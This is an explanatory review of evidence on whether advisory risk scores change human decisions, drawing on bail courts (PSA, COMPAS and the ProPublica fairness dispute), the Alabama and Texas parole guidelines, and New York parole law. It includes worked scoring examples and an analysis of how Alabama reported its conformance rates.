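# Do advisory risk scores change decisions? Evidence from parole boards, courts and public agencies

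## Risk scores, recommendations and how their influence is measured

A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as miss a court date or be rearrested. American judges see risk scores when they set bail or sentence defendants, and parole boards see them when they decide whether to release a prisoner early. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, cites a 2020 survey of state practices that found such tools in every US state's criminal justice system. The score is usually *advisory*, meaning that the decision-maker must or may consider it but does not have to follow it. Alabama's parole board, for example, rarely follows its scoring guidelines. A *decisive* score determines the outcome or bars a person from consideration. Louisiana's parole law includes one.

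When a board is free to ignore a risk score, and often does, the score's accuracy and fairness matter to the extent that the score changes what the board decides. We therefore first need to know how the decisions people make with the score differ from those the same people would have made without it. This difference is the score's *influence*. In *Man and Machine*, their review of the research, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) stress that influence is separate from the quality of the score. A tool can predict better than judges do and still not improve their decisions because they disregard it.

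### From a record to a recommendation

Most of these tools are fairly simple. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which courts use at bail hearings, uses nine facts about a person's age, current charge, past record and missed court dates. Its designers studied about 750,000 past cases to see which facts were associated with missed court dates and new arrests, then assigned points to each fact. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah adopted the PSA statewide, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment*, a page from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, a project that helps courts use the tool.

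Anyone can add up a risk score using the tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). In a hypothetical case, police arrest a 21-year-old man for shoplifting. He has another charge pending and one earlier misdemeanour conviction, and he missed one court date last year.

| Fact about him | Points for missing court | Points for a new arrest | Points for a new violent arrest |
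|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| Total | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Result after conversion | 4 on a scale of 1 to 6 | 5 on a scale of 1 to 6 | No "violence flag" |

If he had been 23, his new-arrest total would have been 5 points and his score a 4. These numbers rank him relative to other defendants, and only roughly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, that reported how well the tools separate people who go on to fail from people who don't. On the usual measure, where 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is perfect, the tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73.

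Scores of 4 and 5 don't determine what a judge should do with him. Someone has to attach a *recommendation*, a suggested action such as "release", to a range of scores. In PSA courts, local officials do this with a grid they draw up. The grid in the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* puts him at Risk Level 4 out of 5, and a violence flag would have moved him up to 5. Another city could put the same pair of scores at level 2 without making an arithmetic error. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* leaves the content of every box to a local team that usually includes judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and police. The team may also move people who face serious violent charges to a higher level whatever their scores, since a first-time defendant scores very low even on a grave charge.

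Kentucky shows how much freedom officials have in setting the cutoff for a recommendation. An older tool there gave defendants up to 24 points, and in 2011 the legislature began recommending release without money bail for everyone who scored below 14. Albright calculates that a cutoff of 4 would have matched how often judges were already releasing defendants without money bail. A cutoff of 2 would have advised judges to be stricter than they were. The tool's predictions are the same under all three cutoffs, so choosing one means deciding how many people should have to pay to leave jail.

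Albright describes a range of four arrangements: (1) the judge gets no score, (2) the judge gets a score with no suggested action, (3) the judge gets a score with a recommendation that they can override, and (4) a rule turns the score directly into an outcome. (An *override* is any decision that departs from the recommendation, whether to release or to detain.) The second and third arrangements are both advisory, and Albright criticizes earlier research for mostly failing to distinguish them. Without that distinction, a study cannot show whether judges responded to the prediction or to the advice.

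### Agreement is not influence

The easiest figure to calculate from court records is the *agreement rate*, the share of decisions that match the recommendation, whatever the reason. It does not measure influence, as the example of two hypothetical courts shows.

In the first court, the tool recommends release for 80 of 100 people, and the judge releases exactly those 80. Agreement is 100%, but the score has no influence because the judge would have released the same 80 people without it.

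In the second court, the judge matches the recommendation in only 60 of 100 cases, but in 20 of those 60 she released someone she would have detained had she not seen it. If her other 80 decisions would have been the same either way, the recommendation changed 20 outcomes in 100 and raised her agreement rate from 40% to 60%. Ranking the two courts by agreement would therefore reverse their order of influence.

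The first court is plausible because judges and tools use many of the same facts. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 22,361 bail decisions made from 2020 to 2025 by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The researchers tried to reproduce each magistrate's decisions with a small decision tree, a chain of at most five simple questions about things like age, pending cases and earlier revocations. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the tree matched at least 85% of decisions.

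That figure somewhat overstates the trees' accuracy, because the researchers had first set aside the cases that no simple rule could explain, between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's total. The magistrates as a group also refused a personal bond (release without paying up front) 82.5% of the time, so a rule that always predicted refusal would have done quite well too. Still, age and pending charges are also PSA factors, and a score built on them could match a good share of these decisions even if no magistrate had looked at it. It would match some magistrates' decisions better than others', since the rulings were the same only about 55% of the time when Manchanda and colleagues paired similar cases from different magistrates.

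*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports on a trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. Bail decisions grew harsher as PSA scores rose, both when the judge had seen the score and when the judge had not.

### How researchers measure influence

Researchers cannot observe the same judge deciding the same case both with and without a risk score, so each research design must approximate the decision that was not made.

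A randomised trial uses chance to decide which cases come with a risk score. In Dane County, a clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. If the last digit was even, staff gave the judge a printout of the PSA scores and the recommendation, and if it was odd they did not. Apart from the printout, the two sets of cases differed only by chance, so a large gap between the decisions would probably be due to the printout. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and the gap was very small among the first 1,891 cases that Imai and colleagues analysed. The judge set no cash bail in 705 of 948 cases with the printout (74.4%) and 705 of 943 without it (74.8%).

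An average like this can hide changes that cancel out. Imai and colleagues saw tentative signs that the printout made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores. Later analyses of the trial, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise them, found no significant effect on the judges' error rates for either sex. A judge who reads the printout in every second case may also pick up its way of weighing a record and apply it to the other cases, which would shrink the measured gap.

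A trial can also vary the score itself instead of whether anyone sees it. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, did this at a selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They built two equally accurate models whose score bands differed for more than 70% of applicants, then randomly chose which model's score admissions officers saw on each of 19,545 applications. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, which is good evidence that the particular number had little influence. The trial did not test whether having a score at all changed how officers read the files, and its result may not hold in a setting as different as a bail court.

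Courts seldom agree to random assignment, so most studies rely on a change in policy. The simplest approach compares decisions before and after a score is introduced, but it is misleading when something else changes at the same time, such as crime rates or legislators' attitudes. A control group helps account for such changes. Suppose a state introduces a release recommendation for low-risk defendants only. Their release rate rises from 30% to 45%, while the rate for high-risk defendants, who get no recommendation, rises from 20% to 25%. The increase in the second group suggests that releases were rising by about 5 percentage points anyway, so the recommendation accounts for the other 10. This estimate assumes that both groups' release rates would have changed by the same amount without the recommendation.

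Another design compares people just on either side of a cut-off. In Kentucky, a defendant with 13 points was recommended for release and one with 14 was not, though two such people are much alike. If release rates drop sharply between 13 and 14, the recommendation is a likely cause, but the label that judges heard also changed at that point, from "moderate" to "high". Albright therefore measures the drop before and after the 2011 law and takes the difference. Even a reliable estimate from this design applies only to people near the cut-off, and is weak evidence about someone with 2 points or 20.

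This evidence is dated. Albright's data run from March 2011 to June 2013 and the Dane County cases stop in 2019, so neither can show how judges respond to scores after years of public argument about them.

### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Researchers can in principle see whether scores influence decisions, because a court records whether it released each person. It is harder to establish whether the decisions got better, because researchers can observe reoffending only among people who are out of jail. They call this difficulty the *selective labels problem*.

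Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 people and 16 of them reoffend. The other 20 are in jail, and anywhere from none to all of them might have reoffended if released, so the true figure for the whole hundred is between 16 and 36. Researchers can't safely assume that the jailed people resemble released people with the same score, because the judge may have jailed them for a reason that the score leaves out, such as a threat in the police report. Money bail also affects who is released. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out, a person may fail to pay bail even when the judge sets it at an affordable amount, so the outcomes that researchers see depend on defendants' means as well as on judges' choices.

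Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a partial remedy. When a court assigns cases to judges at random, researchers can use the behavior of people released by lenient judges to estimate what a strict judge's detainees would have done if released. For people whom even the most lenient judge would detain, researchers have to rely on assumptions.

The same problem makes it hard to test for *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough checking, even when other information contradicts it. A high agreement rate doesn't establish automation bias, since the suggestions may be right. The test needs suggestions known to be wrong, which medical experiments can provide. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters had made 12 of the ratings wrong.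 Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the supposed AI rating was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Those figures don't carry over to a courtroom. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of the bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable the person is. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign of over-reliance in the court studies they review, where overrides are common and the tools have modest effects at most. That is some reassurance, but the studies cover few tools, and bail decisions have no known correct answer against which anyone could check a tool's suggestion.

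People can also show *selective adherence*, which means following a recommendation more readily for some groups or when it confirms what they already believed. A judge who accepts "release" recommendations for white defendants but often overrides them for Black defendants will make unequal decisions even if the score is even-handed. Her overall agreement rate might not reveal the difference.

### The COMPAS dispute

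The best-known argument about risk scores was mainly about racial bias, not about whether the scores change decisions. It began when Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported in *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the American news organisation ProPublica, that a commercial tool called COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold it, rejected the charge.

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and checked who had a new arrest within two years. The scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted 5 and above as higher risk.

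| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Scored higher risk, among those with no new arrest | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Scored low risk, among those with a new arrest | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Had a new arrest, among those scored higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica's case rests on the first two rows. The first row is the *false positive rate*, the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the tool labelled high risk. For Black defendants it was 805 out of 1,795, nearly twice the rate for white defendants. Northpointe pointed to the bottom row, where a higher-risk label means about the same thing for both groups. In their rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores and colleagues argued for a related test, *calibration*, which COMPAS roughly passes. A tool is calibrated when people with the same score have the predicted outcome equally often in every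 group.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in building ProPublica's dataset had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error also distorted figures like those in the bottom row, but it barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, so the disparity in those rates that started the argument remained.

Both sides could be right about their own numbers, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained why. Let $p$ be the share of a group who reoffend, PPV the share of those labelled high risk who reoffend, and FNR the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low risk. The false positive rate then follows:

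$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

In the Broward data, the reoffending rate $p$ was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. A hypothetical tool with a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40% in both groups would have a false positive rate of about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. As long as the reoffending rates differ, no adjustment can equalise the PPV, FNR and false positive rate across the two groups unless the tool predicts perfectly.

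All of these figures describe the score. A false positive in ProPublica's table is a person with a score of 5 or above and no new arrest, and the table doesn't show whether a judge set higher bail because of that score. Imai and colleagues make the same criticism of most of the literature that the dispute prompted. Chouldechova calculated how the error rates would affect defendants' penalties, but for a hypothetical rule under which everyone above the cutoff gets the heavier penalty, which makes the score decisive. Under such a rule, with ProPublica's figures and penalties 100 days apart, Black defendants who never reoffend would serve on average about 21 days more than white defendants who never reoffend. The score adds nothing to the gap between the two groups if judges ignore it, but it can add more than 21 days if they follow high scores mainly when the defendant is Black. *Algorithms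 in Judges’ Hands*, a later study of the same county, examined how COMPAS affected judges' decisions to incarcerate people, using more than ten thousand court records compiled from before and after the tool was introduced.

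## Alabama: a parole board that rarely follows its scoring guidelines

Alabama's three-member Board of Pardons and Paroles decides which eligible prisoners to release early. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, it granted parole in 589 of 2,562 cases (23%), while its scoring guidelines recommended parole in 79%. Both figures come from the Alabama Bureau of Pardons and Paroles' *September 2025 Monthly Statistical Report*. The Bureau, which supports the board, also publishes a "conformance rate", but this is harder to interpret than it appears.

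### How the worksheet leads to a recommendation

The guidelines are a six-item worksheet in which points count against release. The table gives the points in the Alabama Board of Pardons and Paroles' *Parole Guidelines* (2020), the version that applied until autumn 2025.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Severity of the offence | Low 0, moderate 1, high 2 |
| Risk category | Low 0, moderate 2, high 3, very high 5 |
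| Prison discipline in the past 12 months | No offences 0, non-violent only 1, one violent 2, two or more violent 5 |
| Required programmes | Completed or reasonable effort 0, no reasonable effort 2, refused or expelled 3 |
| Re-entry plan (housing, work, treatment) | Complete 0, in development 1, no effort 2 |
| Stakeholder and community input | Support 0, neutral or none 1, opposition 2 |

The guidelines recommend granting parole for a total of 7 or less and denying it for 8 or more. Only the second item is strictly a risk score. It usually comes from the Ohio Risk Assessment System, a general tool that sorts people into four categories. Sex offenders are also scored on the specialised Static-99, and the higher of the two results counts. The risk category contributes at most 5 of the 19 possible points.

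Suppose a hypothetical applicant has a high-severity offence (2 points), a moderate risk category (2) and one non-violent disciplinary offence (1). He has finished his programmes (0) and is still working on a re-entry plan (1). If nobody writes for or against him (1), his total is 7 and the recommendation is for parole. Opposition to his release would raise the total to 8 and change the recommendation to denial, though his risk category would be the same.

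Under the Alabama Code's *Standards for Release of Prisoners on Parole* (2026), the guidelines "shall serve as an aid in the parole process". They must be "actuarially based", meaning based on statistics about past outcomes, and the board must review them every three years. The law describes public safety as the board's paramount duty. The board may release a prisoner only if it believes that he meets its criteria and guidelines, so a good score is closer to a condition for parole than a right to it.

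### Two meanings of "conformance"

The Bureau's *Parole Guideline Conformance Rate by Month* (2020) shows a recommended grant rate of 71% for the year to July 2020, an actual grant rate of 17% and a conformance rate of 48%. In April 2025 the board granted parole to 40 of 271 applicants, and the Bureau reported conformance of 19%. Most of the apparent fall in conformance comes from a change in the formula used to calculate it, rather than from the board becoming less willing to follow its guidelines.

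Conformance could mean the share of all decisions that match the worksheet's recommendation, or the share of people recommended for parole who receive it. In September 2025, the board decided 182 cases. The worksheet favoured parole in 144 and denial in 38, and the board granted parole in 53. If all 53 grants went to people recommended for parole, the board followed the worksheet in 91 cases (53 grants and 38 denials), or 50%, but paroled only 37% of the people recommended. The Bureau reported 37%, although its footnote defines conformance as the percentage of cases where the board's decisions matched the recommendation.

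The table below applies the same arithmetic to other periods. Its last two columns assume that the board granted parole only to people recommended for parole. If it also paroled some people against the recommendation, the true figures are lower.

| Period | Recommended | Granted | Reported conformance | Granted ÷ recommended | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 78% | 9% | 31% | 12% | 31% |
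| July 2020 | 69% | 21% | 52% | 30% | 52% |
| Fiscal 2020 to July | 71% | 17% | 48% | 24% | 46% |
| April 2025 | 76% | 15% | 19% | 19% | 39% |
| September 2025 | 79% | 29% | 37% | 37% | 50% |
| Fiscal 2025 | 79% | 23% | 29% | 29% | 44% |

The 2020 figures fit the agreement rate, and the 2025 figures fit the other formula. The year-to-date row for 2020 is off by two points, probably because the Bureau measured conformance only from May, while the 17% covers the fiscal year from October. The switch had probably happened by fiscal 2023. Alabama Daily News' *Amid legislative pressure, Alabama parole board proposes new release guidelines* (2025) gives a conformance rate of 12% for that year, when the board granted parole in 8% of cases. For 12% to be the agreement rate, the worksheet would have had to recommend parole for about 96% of applicants.

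When the same formula is used for every year, the board's rates changed little between 2020 and 2025. The board released roughly a quarter of the people its worksheet recommended for release. Its decisions matched the worksheet's recommendations a little under 50% of the time, about the rate expected from tossing a coin.

Reporters understandably accepted the Bureau's footnote as accurate. The Alabama Baptist's *Alabama's parole grant rate dips to lowest number in 2 years* (2025) reported that the board "conformed to its guidelines 37% of the time" in November 2024. The guidelines recommended parole in 80% of cases that month and the board granted it in 30%, so the agreement rate could have been as high as 50%.

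### A benchmark for legislators, and a new worksheet

The board's grant rate fell from 53% in fiscal 2018 to 31% in 2019, 20% in 2020 and 8% in 2023. The 2020 worksheet can't have started the decline, which was already under way, but it gave critics a standard that the board itself had adopted.

Comparing Alabama's parole rate with its own guidelines makes for a sharper criticism than comparing it with other states' rates, because prison populations and parole rules differ so much between states. The Prison Policy Initiative's *Parole in Perspective*, a survey with grant rates as of July 2025, lists 76% for Wyoming and 4% for South Carolina, and it is hard to tell from those numbers what Alabama's rate should be. Wakeley (2025) instead compares the 26% of applicants who got parole in 2024 with the 81% whom the guidelines recommended, in *Alabama's parole system is still broken. How can we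 fix it?*, a paper for the advocacy group Alabama Arise. (The Bureau's figure for fiscal 2024 is 20%. Wakeley may have used the calendar year.) Darrington (2023) quoted Alison Mollman, interim legal director of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Alabama, who called on the board to follow "the law and their own guidelines".

According to Alabama Daily News, members of the legislature's prison oversight committee confronted the board about its low conformance rate in late 2024. Representative Chris England, a Democrat, had filed bills for several years to increase oversight of the board. Senator Clyde Chambliss, a Republican, proposed enlarging it from three members to five and letting the members choose their own chair. Neither legislator's bill passed in 2025, but Chambliss amended the state's 2026 budget to make part of the board's funding depend on it revising the guidelines.

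The budget condition went further than the parole statute, which requires a review every three years but doesn't require any changes. The board had considered revisions in February 2024 and made none, as it acknowledges in *Alabama Parole Board Releases Revised Guidelines* (2025). With money at stake, it adopted a new worksheet in July 2025.

The board described the increase in the weight of offence severity as small. The draft also puts more weight on repeated violence in prison, gives credit for education and trade certificates, and adds a neutral result for evenly balanced cases. According to Alabama Political Reporter's *Bureau of Pardons and Paroles board proposes scoring guideline changes* (2025), severity could add up to 4 points instead of 2, with the maximum for sex offences and felonies involving personal injury. A total of 5 or less would favour parole, 6 to 8 would be neutral,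 and 9 or more would favour denial.

Alabama Daily News reported that the higher threshold for denial gave applicants more leeway, but the threshold for a favourable recommendation fell from 7 to 5 while the points went up. If the hypothetical applicant with 7 points had injured someone, he would gain two points for severity and go from a recommendation for parole to one against it, with no change in his behaviour or risk category.

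Legislators had required the board to revise its worksheet. Under the new worksheet, the share of applicants recommended for parole fell from 79% in September 2025 to 6% in October, according to the Bureau's *October 2025 Monthly Statistical Report*, the first to use it. The board granted parole to 54 of 309 applicants in October (17%), so it was now more lenient than its guidelines, even though it was not releasing more people.

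The Bureau also replaced its published conformance rate with a "concurrence rate", which was 90% in October. The previous formula would have been useless by then, since dividing grants by recommendations gives nearly 300%. The board granted parole in 62% of the cases with a favourable recommendation, or about 12 of 19, so some 42 grants went to people with neutral or unfavourable scores. If the Bureau had counted neutral cases as recommendations to deny, these 42 grants and the 7 denials of recommended people would have brought concurrence down to about 84%. It apparently leaves neutral cases out, so the new rate isn't quite the agreement rate. Most of the remaining cases are denials that matched the worksheet's result, so a board that denied every applicant would also have a high concurrence rate.

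This has already caused confusion. The Bureau's *November 2025 Monthly Statistical Report* shows that the guidelines suggested parole in 9% of hearings, or about 20 of 224, and that the board denied parole in about 12 of those 20. But Alabama Political Reporter's *Alabama parole grant rate remains low in November report* told readers that in most November hearings the board denied parole even when the guidelines suggested release.

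From October 2025 to June 2026, the board granted parole in 21% of cases, while the guidelines suggested granting it in 13%. The board's decisions matched the guidelines in 87% of cases, according to the Bureau's *June 2026 Monthly Statistical Report*. ALPRP's *Alabama Corrections Data & Accountability* (2026), an unofficial compilation of state reports, puts the total through August at 560 grants in 2,752 hearings, or 20.3%. These figures all cover the 2025 worksheet. The board adopted another replacement on July 15, 2026, and its *Certification of Administrative Rules* (2026) set October 1 as the new form's effective date.

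### Did the scores influence anyone?

A board can reject most recommendations and still give some weight to the risk score behind them. If Alabama's board had ignored risk and everything related to it, its grant rates would have been about the same in every risk category. The rates below come from the Bureau's *Yearly Totals Parole Decision Outcomes & Guideline Conformance* (2020) and its September 2025 report.

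| Risk category | Fiscal 2019 | Fiscal 2020 to July | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 19% | 26% |
| Moderate | 39% | 25% | 25% |
| High | 21% | 12% | 18% |
| Very high | 12% | 16% | 3% |

The board's decisions were related to risk, but not at the lower end of the scale. In fiscal 2019 low-risk applicants were about three times as likely to get parole as very-high-risk applicants, and in 2025 the board released only 3 of 118 people in the highest-risk category. But low-risk applicants were no more likely to get parole than moderate-risk applicants in 2025, and were less likely to get it in the earlier years. In September 2025 the board turned down 41 of 65 low-risk applicants, although all 65 had a recommendation for parole.

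Even where decisions follow risk, that is weak evidence that the scores influenced them, because board members read each applicant's criminal history and prison record anyway. The fiscal 2019 decisions also predate the 2020 worksheet.

Grant rates varied more with other factors, such as whether the offence was violent, than with risk level. In fiscal 2025 the board granted parole to 34% of applicants with non-violent offences and 11% of those with violent ones. Holmes (2026), in *Parole applicants' low-risk status has little effect on outcomes*, reports an ACLU analysis that found opposition at hearings sharply reduced the chance of release. Alabama does not let applicants speak at their own hearings, though the board said in 2025 that it would start accepting prerecorded videos from them.

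The change of worksheet in October 2025 is a better test, because the recommendations changed abruptly while the board's job stayed the same. Between September and October, the share of applicants recommended for parole fell by 73 percentage points, and the grant rate fell by 12 points, from 29% to 17%. Part of the fall in the grant rate came from a different mix of cases, since violent offences made up 52% of cases in September and 66% in October. With September's mix, October's grant rate would have been about 21%. The remaining 8-point drop could be due to the new worksheet, other differences between the applicants, or chance.

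The grant rate was back up to 31% by May 2026, although the worksheet was the same and only 20% of applicants were recommended for parole. It had jumped earlier, from 18% to 29% between June and July 2025, when the board had a new chair but the same worksheet. The recommendations may have had some influence, but probably much less than who was on the board and which cases it heard.

The board may also follow its guidelines more often for white applicants than for Black applicants. In fiscal 2025, grants equalled 32% of recommendations for white applicants and 26% for Black applicants. The racial gap in grant rates was wider in 2020, when the board granted parole to white applicants at double the rate of Black applicants, as Shelburne reported in *Grim Outlook For Parole-Eligible People In Alabama Prisons*. These comparisons don't adjust for the offence or for opposition at the hearing, so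 they can't show that board members treated the same recommendation differently because of race.

### The board's reasons and its critics' replies

The board generally defends its decisions by saying that the worksheet gives only a baseline. In its 2025 announcement, it said that members also weigh the applicant's file, social and criminal history, and testimony at the hearing. These factors might reasonably explain any single departure from the recommendation. They explain less convincingly why the departures overwhelmingly went one way for five years, since testimony and files should sometimes favour an applicant with a poor score.

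Cam Ward, who directs the Bureau, gave Alabama Daily News a different reason for low grant rates. He argued that sentencing reforms had kept many less serious offenders out of prison, so the people who now come up for parole are harder cases. He thought the rate would settle at around 28% to 30% and never return to 50%. Changes in the prison population may well explain some of the decline since 2018, but a fall from 53% to 31% in a single year seems too fast for them to be the main cause. His argument also doesn't explain the gap between recommendations and decisions, because the same harder cases were scored on the worksheet and 79% of them still received a recommendation for parole.

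The ACLU's Mollman rejected the public safety rationale and called the board's decisions retributive. Her organisation's Campaign for Smart Justice sent observers to 267 hearings in the summer of 2023. Its *Parole Watch Report* found that the board denied most applicants from work-release centres, although the prison system had already judged them safe enough to hold jobs in the community.

Critics who want the board to follow its guidelines may still object to what the guidelines contain. In *Comment on Alabama Board of Pardons and Paroles Rule No. 640-X-A-2*, written on behalf of the non-profit Alabama Appleseed, Crowder, Fuqua and McKeithen (2025) objected to nearly every item in the 2025 draft. They argued that extra points for severity penalise prisoners for something they cannot change, and cited federal data in which people released after property offences were the most likely to be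 rearrested. A case with a victim could also count against an applicant twice, once under severity and again if the victim opposed release.

They objected that the discipline item covers only the past 12 months. A prisoner who spent that year in segregation after a serious assault could score zero, while someone with a decades-long clean record could get a point for having an extra packet of ketchup. On re-entry plans, they said only two of the dozens of clients they had represented over 15 years had found a job before the hearing. They also reported that the attorney general's office and a victims' group oppose parole for nearly everyone convicted of a violent offence. If so, the points for opposition often add little information about the particular applicant.

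These criticisms weaken the worksheet as a standard for judging the board's decisions, because departing from its recommendation isn't necessarily a mistake if some of its items measure risk poorly. The board could defend its departures by explaining them, but Alabama Political Reporter says it departs from the scores without clear explanations. New York's board, by contrast, is required to explain its departures.

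### Texas, where approval rates follow the guidelines

Texas gives its guidelines much the same legal status as Alabama does. Its board's rules describe them as "an aid in the parole decision process" and leave the decision to the panel that votes on the case. Staff combine a risk level with the severity of the offence to place each applicant on a scale from 1 (the poorest prospects) to 7 (the best). The Texas Board of Pardons and Paroles' *Parole Guidelines Annual Report FY 2025* (2026) compares approvals at each point on this scale with a recommended range.

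| Guideline level | Cases | Approved | Recommended range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 8% | 0–20% |
| 2 | 5,224 | 24% | 15–35% |
| 3 | 12,662 | 28% | 25–40% |
| 4 | 17,033 | 34% | 30–45% |
| 5 | 14,954 | 41% | 35–50% |
| 6 | 15,590 | 53% | 45–70% |
| 7 | 3,085 | 78% | 65–100% |

The approval rate rises at every level and is always within the range. Approvals therefore follow the levels much more closely than in Alabama, but the ranges are easy to meet because they overlap so much. A panel could treat levels 2 to 5, which cover 73% of cases, as identical, approve 35% of applicants at each, and still be within all four ranges. The board also adjusted the ranges in 2015, partly because it expected actual approval rates to fall within them more often as a result.

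The figures also don't measure how much the guideline levels influence decisions, since Texas panels would presumably favour people with minor offences and good prison records without them. Panel members don't see the running approval rates when they vote, so they can't be adjusting individual decisions to keep the rates within the ranges.

The Texas report avoids Alabama's confusion over conformance because its recommendations apply to groups, so a single decision can't conform to or depart from a range of 30% to 45%. However, this gives applicants a vaguer benchmark. Under Alabama's 2020 worksheet, a prisoner with 7 points could cite a recommendation for his own release. A Texas prisoner at level 7 knows that the board expects to approve at least 65% of prisoners at his level, but not whether he should be one of them.

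## New York and Pennsylvania: what parole boards did with risk forecasts

New York's parole board sees about 10,000 people a year. Unlike Alabama's board, it must explain its decision when it denies parole to someone with a low risk score. The scores come from COMPAS, the commercial tool at issue in the ProPublica dispute. New York's version rates each applicant low, medium or high on several scales, including violence, arrest and absconding (failing to report to a parole officer). These predictions come with no recommendation, so the board's members, called commissioners, must decide what a low score implies.

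### A duty to consider the score, then a duty to explain

Until 2011, New York law made risk assessments optional for the parole board. An amendment that year required the board to write procedures that "incorporate risk and needs principles" to measure an applicant's rehabilitation and chances of success after release. Laqueur and Copus (2022) write in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions* that legislators wanted to counter the board's tendency to concentrate on the original crime. In October 2011 the commissioners received a memo instructing them to use COMPAS in their decisions.

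But the legislators kept the old test for release, which an appeals court quoted in *Hibbert v. New York State Division of Parole* (2023). The board must ask whether the applicant "will live and remain at liberty without violating the law" and whether release would "so deprecate the seriousness of [the] crime as to undermine respect for the law". A low COMPAS score bears only on the first question, so the board can still deny release on the second to an applicant who is very unlikely to offend again.

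In *Montane v Evans* (2014), the same court had already ruled on how much the amendment changed. The board had denied parole to a man serving 3 to 9 years for a drug conspiracy, and a trial judge annulled the denial because the board had looked almost exclusively at his crime. The appeals court reversed the judge's ruling. Presiding Justice Peters wrote that the new procedures were "clearly not intended to be determinative" and that the board could put more weight on the gravity of the crime than on other factors. At oral argument in *Matter of Linares* (2015), a prisoner's lawyer complained to New York's highest court that board members could use COMPAS "in any manner they wish".

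A regulation narrowed that freedom in September 2017. Under *Parole release decision-making*, in N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs., commissioners who depart from the scores when denying release must name the scale in question and give "an individualized reason for such departure". They need no such explanation to release someone with a high score. The regulation doesn't specify which reasons are good enough, and it still lists the seriousness of the offence as a factor to consider.

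It isn't obvious what counts as a departure from the score. If commissioners accept that a man is low risk but deny him parole because of his crime, they arguably haven't disagreed with the score. In a Dutchess County case from the New York Courts (2024), the prisoner complained that the board never stated whether it was departing from his low scores, though some of its language suggested that it was.

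Judges have reviewed some denials more strictly than others. Everton Hibbert, who had killed the mother of his two-year-old child, had a low COMPAS score. The appeals court upheld the board's denial in 2023, noting that he had refused substance abuse and anger management programmes. Its opinion doesn't discuss the board's duty to explain a departure from the scores. In *Green v Towns* (2024), the trial judge Leslie Stroth set aside a denial largely because the board hadn't met this duty. The board had written that it was departing from Yvette Green's low scores, "particularly felony violence, arrest and criminal involvement", but Stroth didn't accept any of its reasons as individual to her. (Stroth also faulted the board for not specifying a scale, although the quoted phrase appears to name three.) Another appeals court went further and found a denial irrational, according to New York Appellate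 Digest's *Denial of Parole Was Irrational*. The applicant had committed murder at 17, earned three college degrees in prison and scored as low risk.

Even a prisoner who wins in court usually gets a new interview rather than release. Stroth ordered the board either to grant Green parole or to identify each scale it was departing from and explain why. *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* (Heller, Green and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 11% of denials are overturned on appeal, often because of technicalities such as failing to mention a required factor. The regulation therefore constrains commissioners' written explanations more than their decisions.

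*Senate Bill S1861* (2025) would make the assessment "presumptive evidence" of a person's risk of reoffending and allow the board to override it only with detailed, individual reasons. Legislators have introduced versions of this bill in every session since 2015–16. The current statute, published in the New York State Senate's *State board of parole; functions, powers and duties* (2025), still requires only procedures that "assist" the board.

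### What 168 denials can show

Heller and colleagues wrote their report for the Vera Institute of Justice, which campaigns for changes in criminal justice. They read 168 transcripts of interviews in which 122 people, all serving life sentences, were denied parole. In 85% of the transcripts the applicant had low scores for violence and arrest, and in only 1% a high score. Most of the rest had no mention of a score.

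The commissioners cited only the original crime in 60% of the denials, only public safety in 10%, and both in 30%. When they explained a departure from COMPAS, they usually cited the crime. In one decision, they acknowledged low scores but wrote that "these factors must be weighed against the magnitude of your crime". In another, they cited the applicant's "inflated opinion" of himself or herself.

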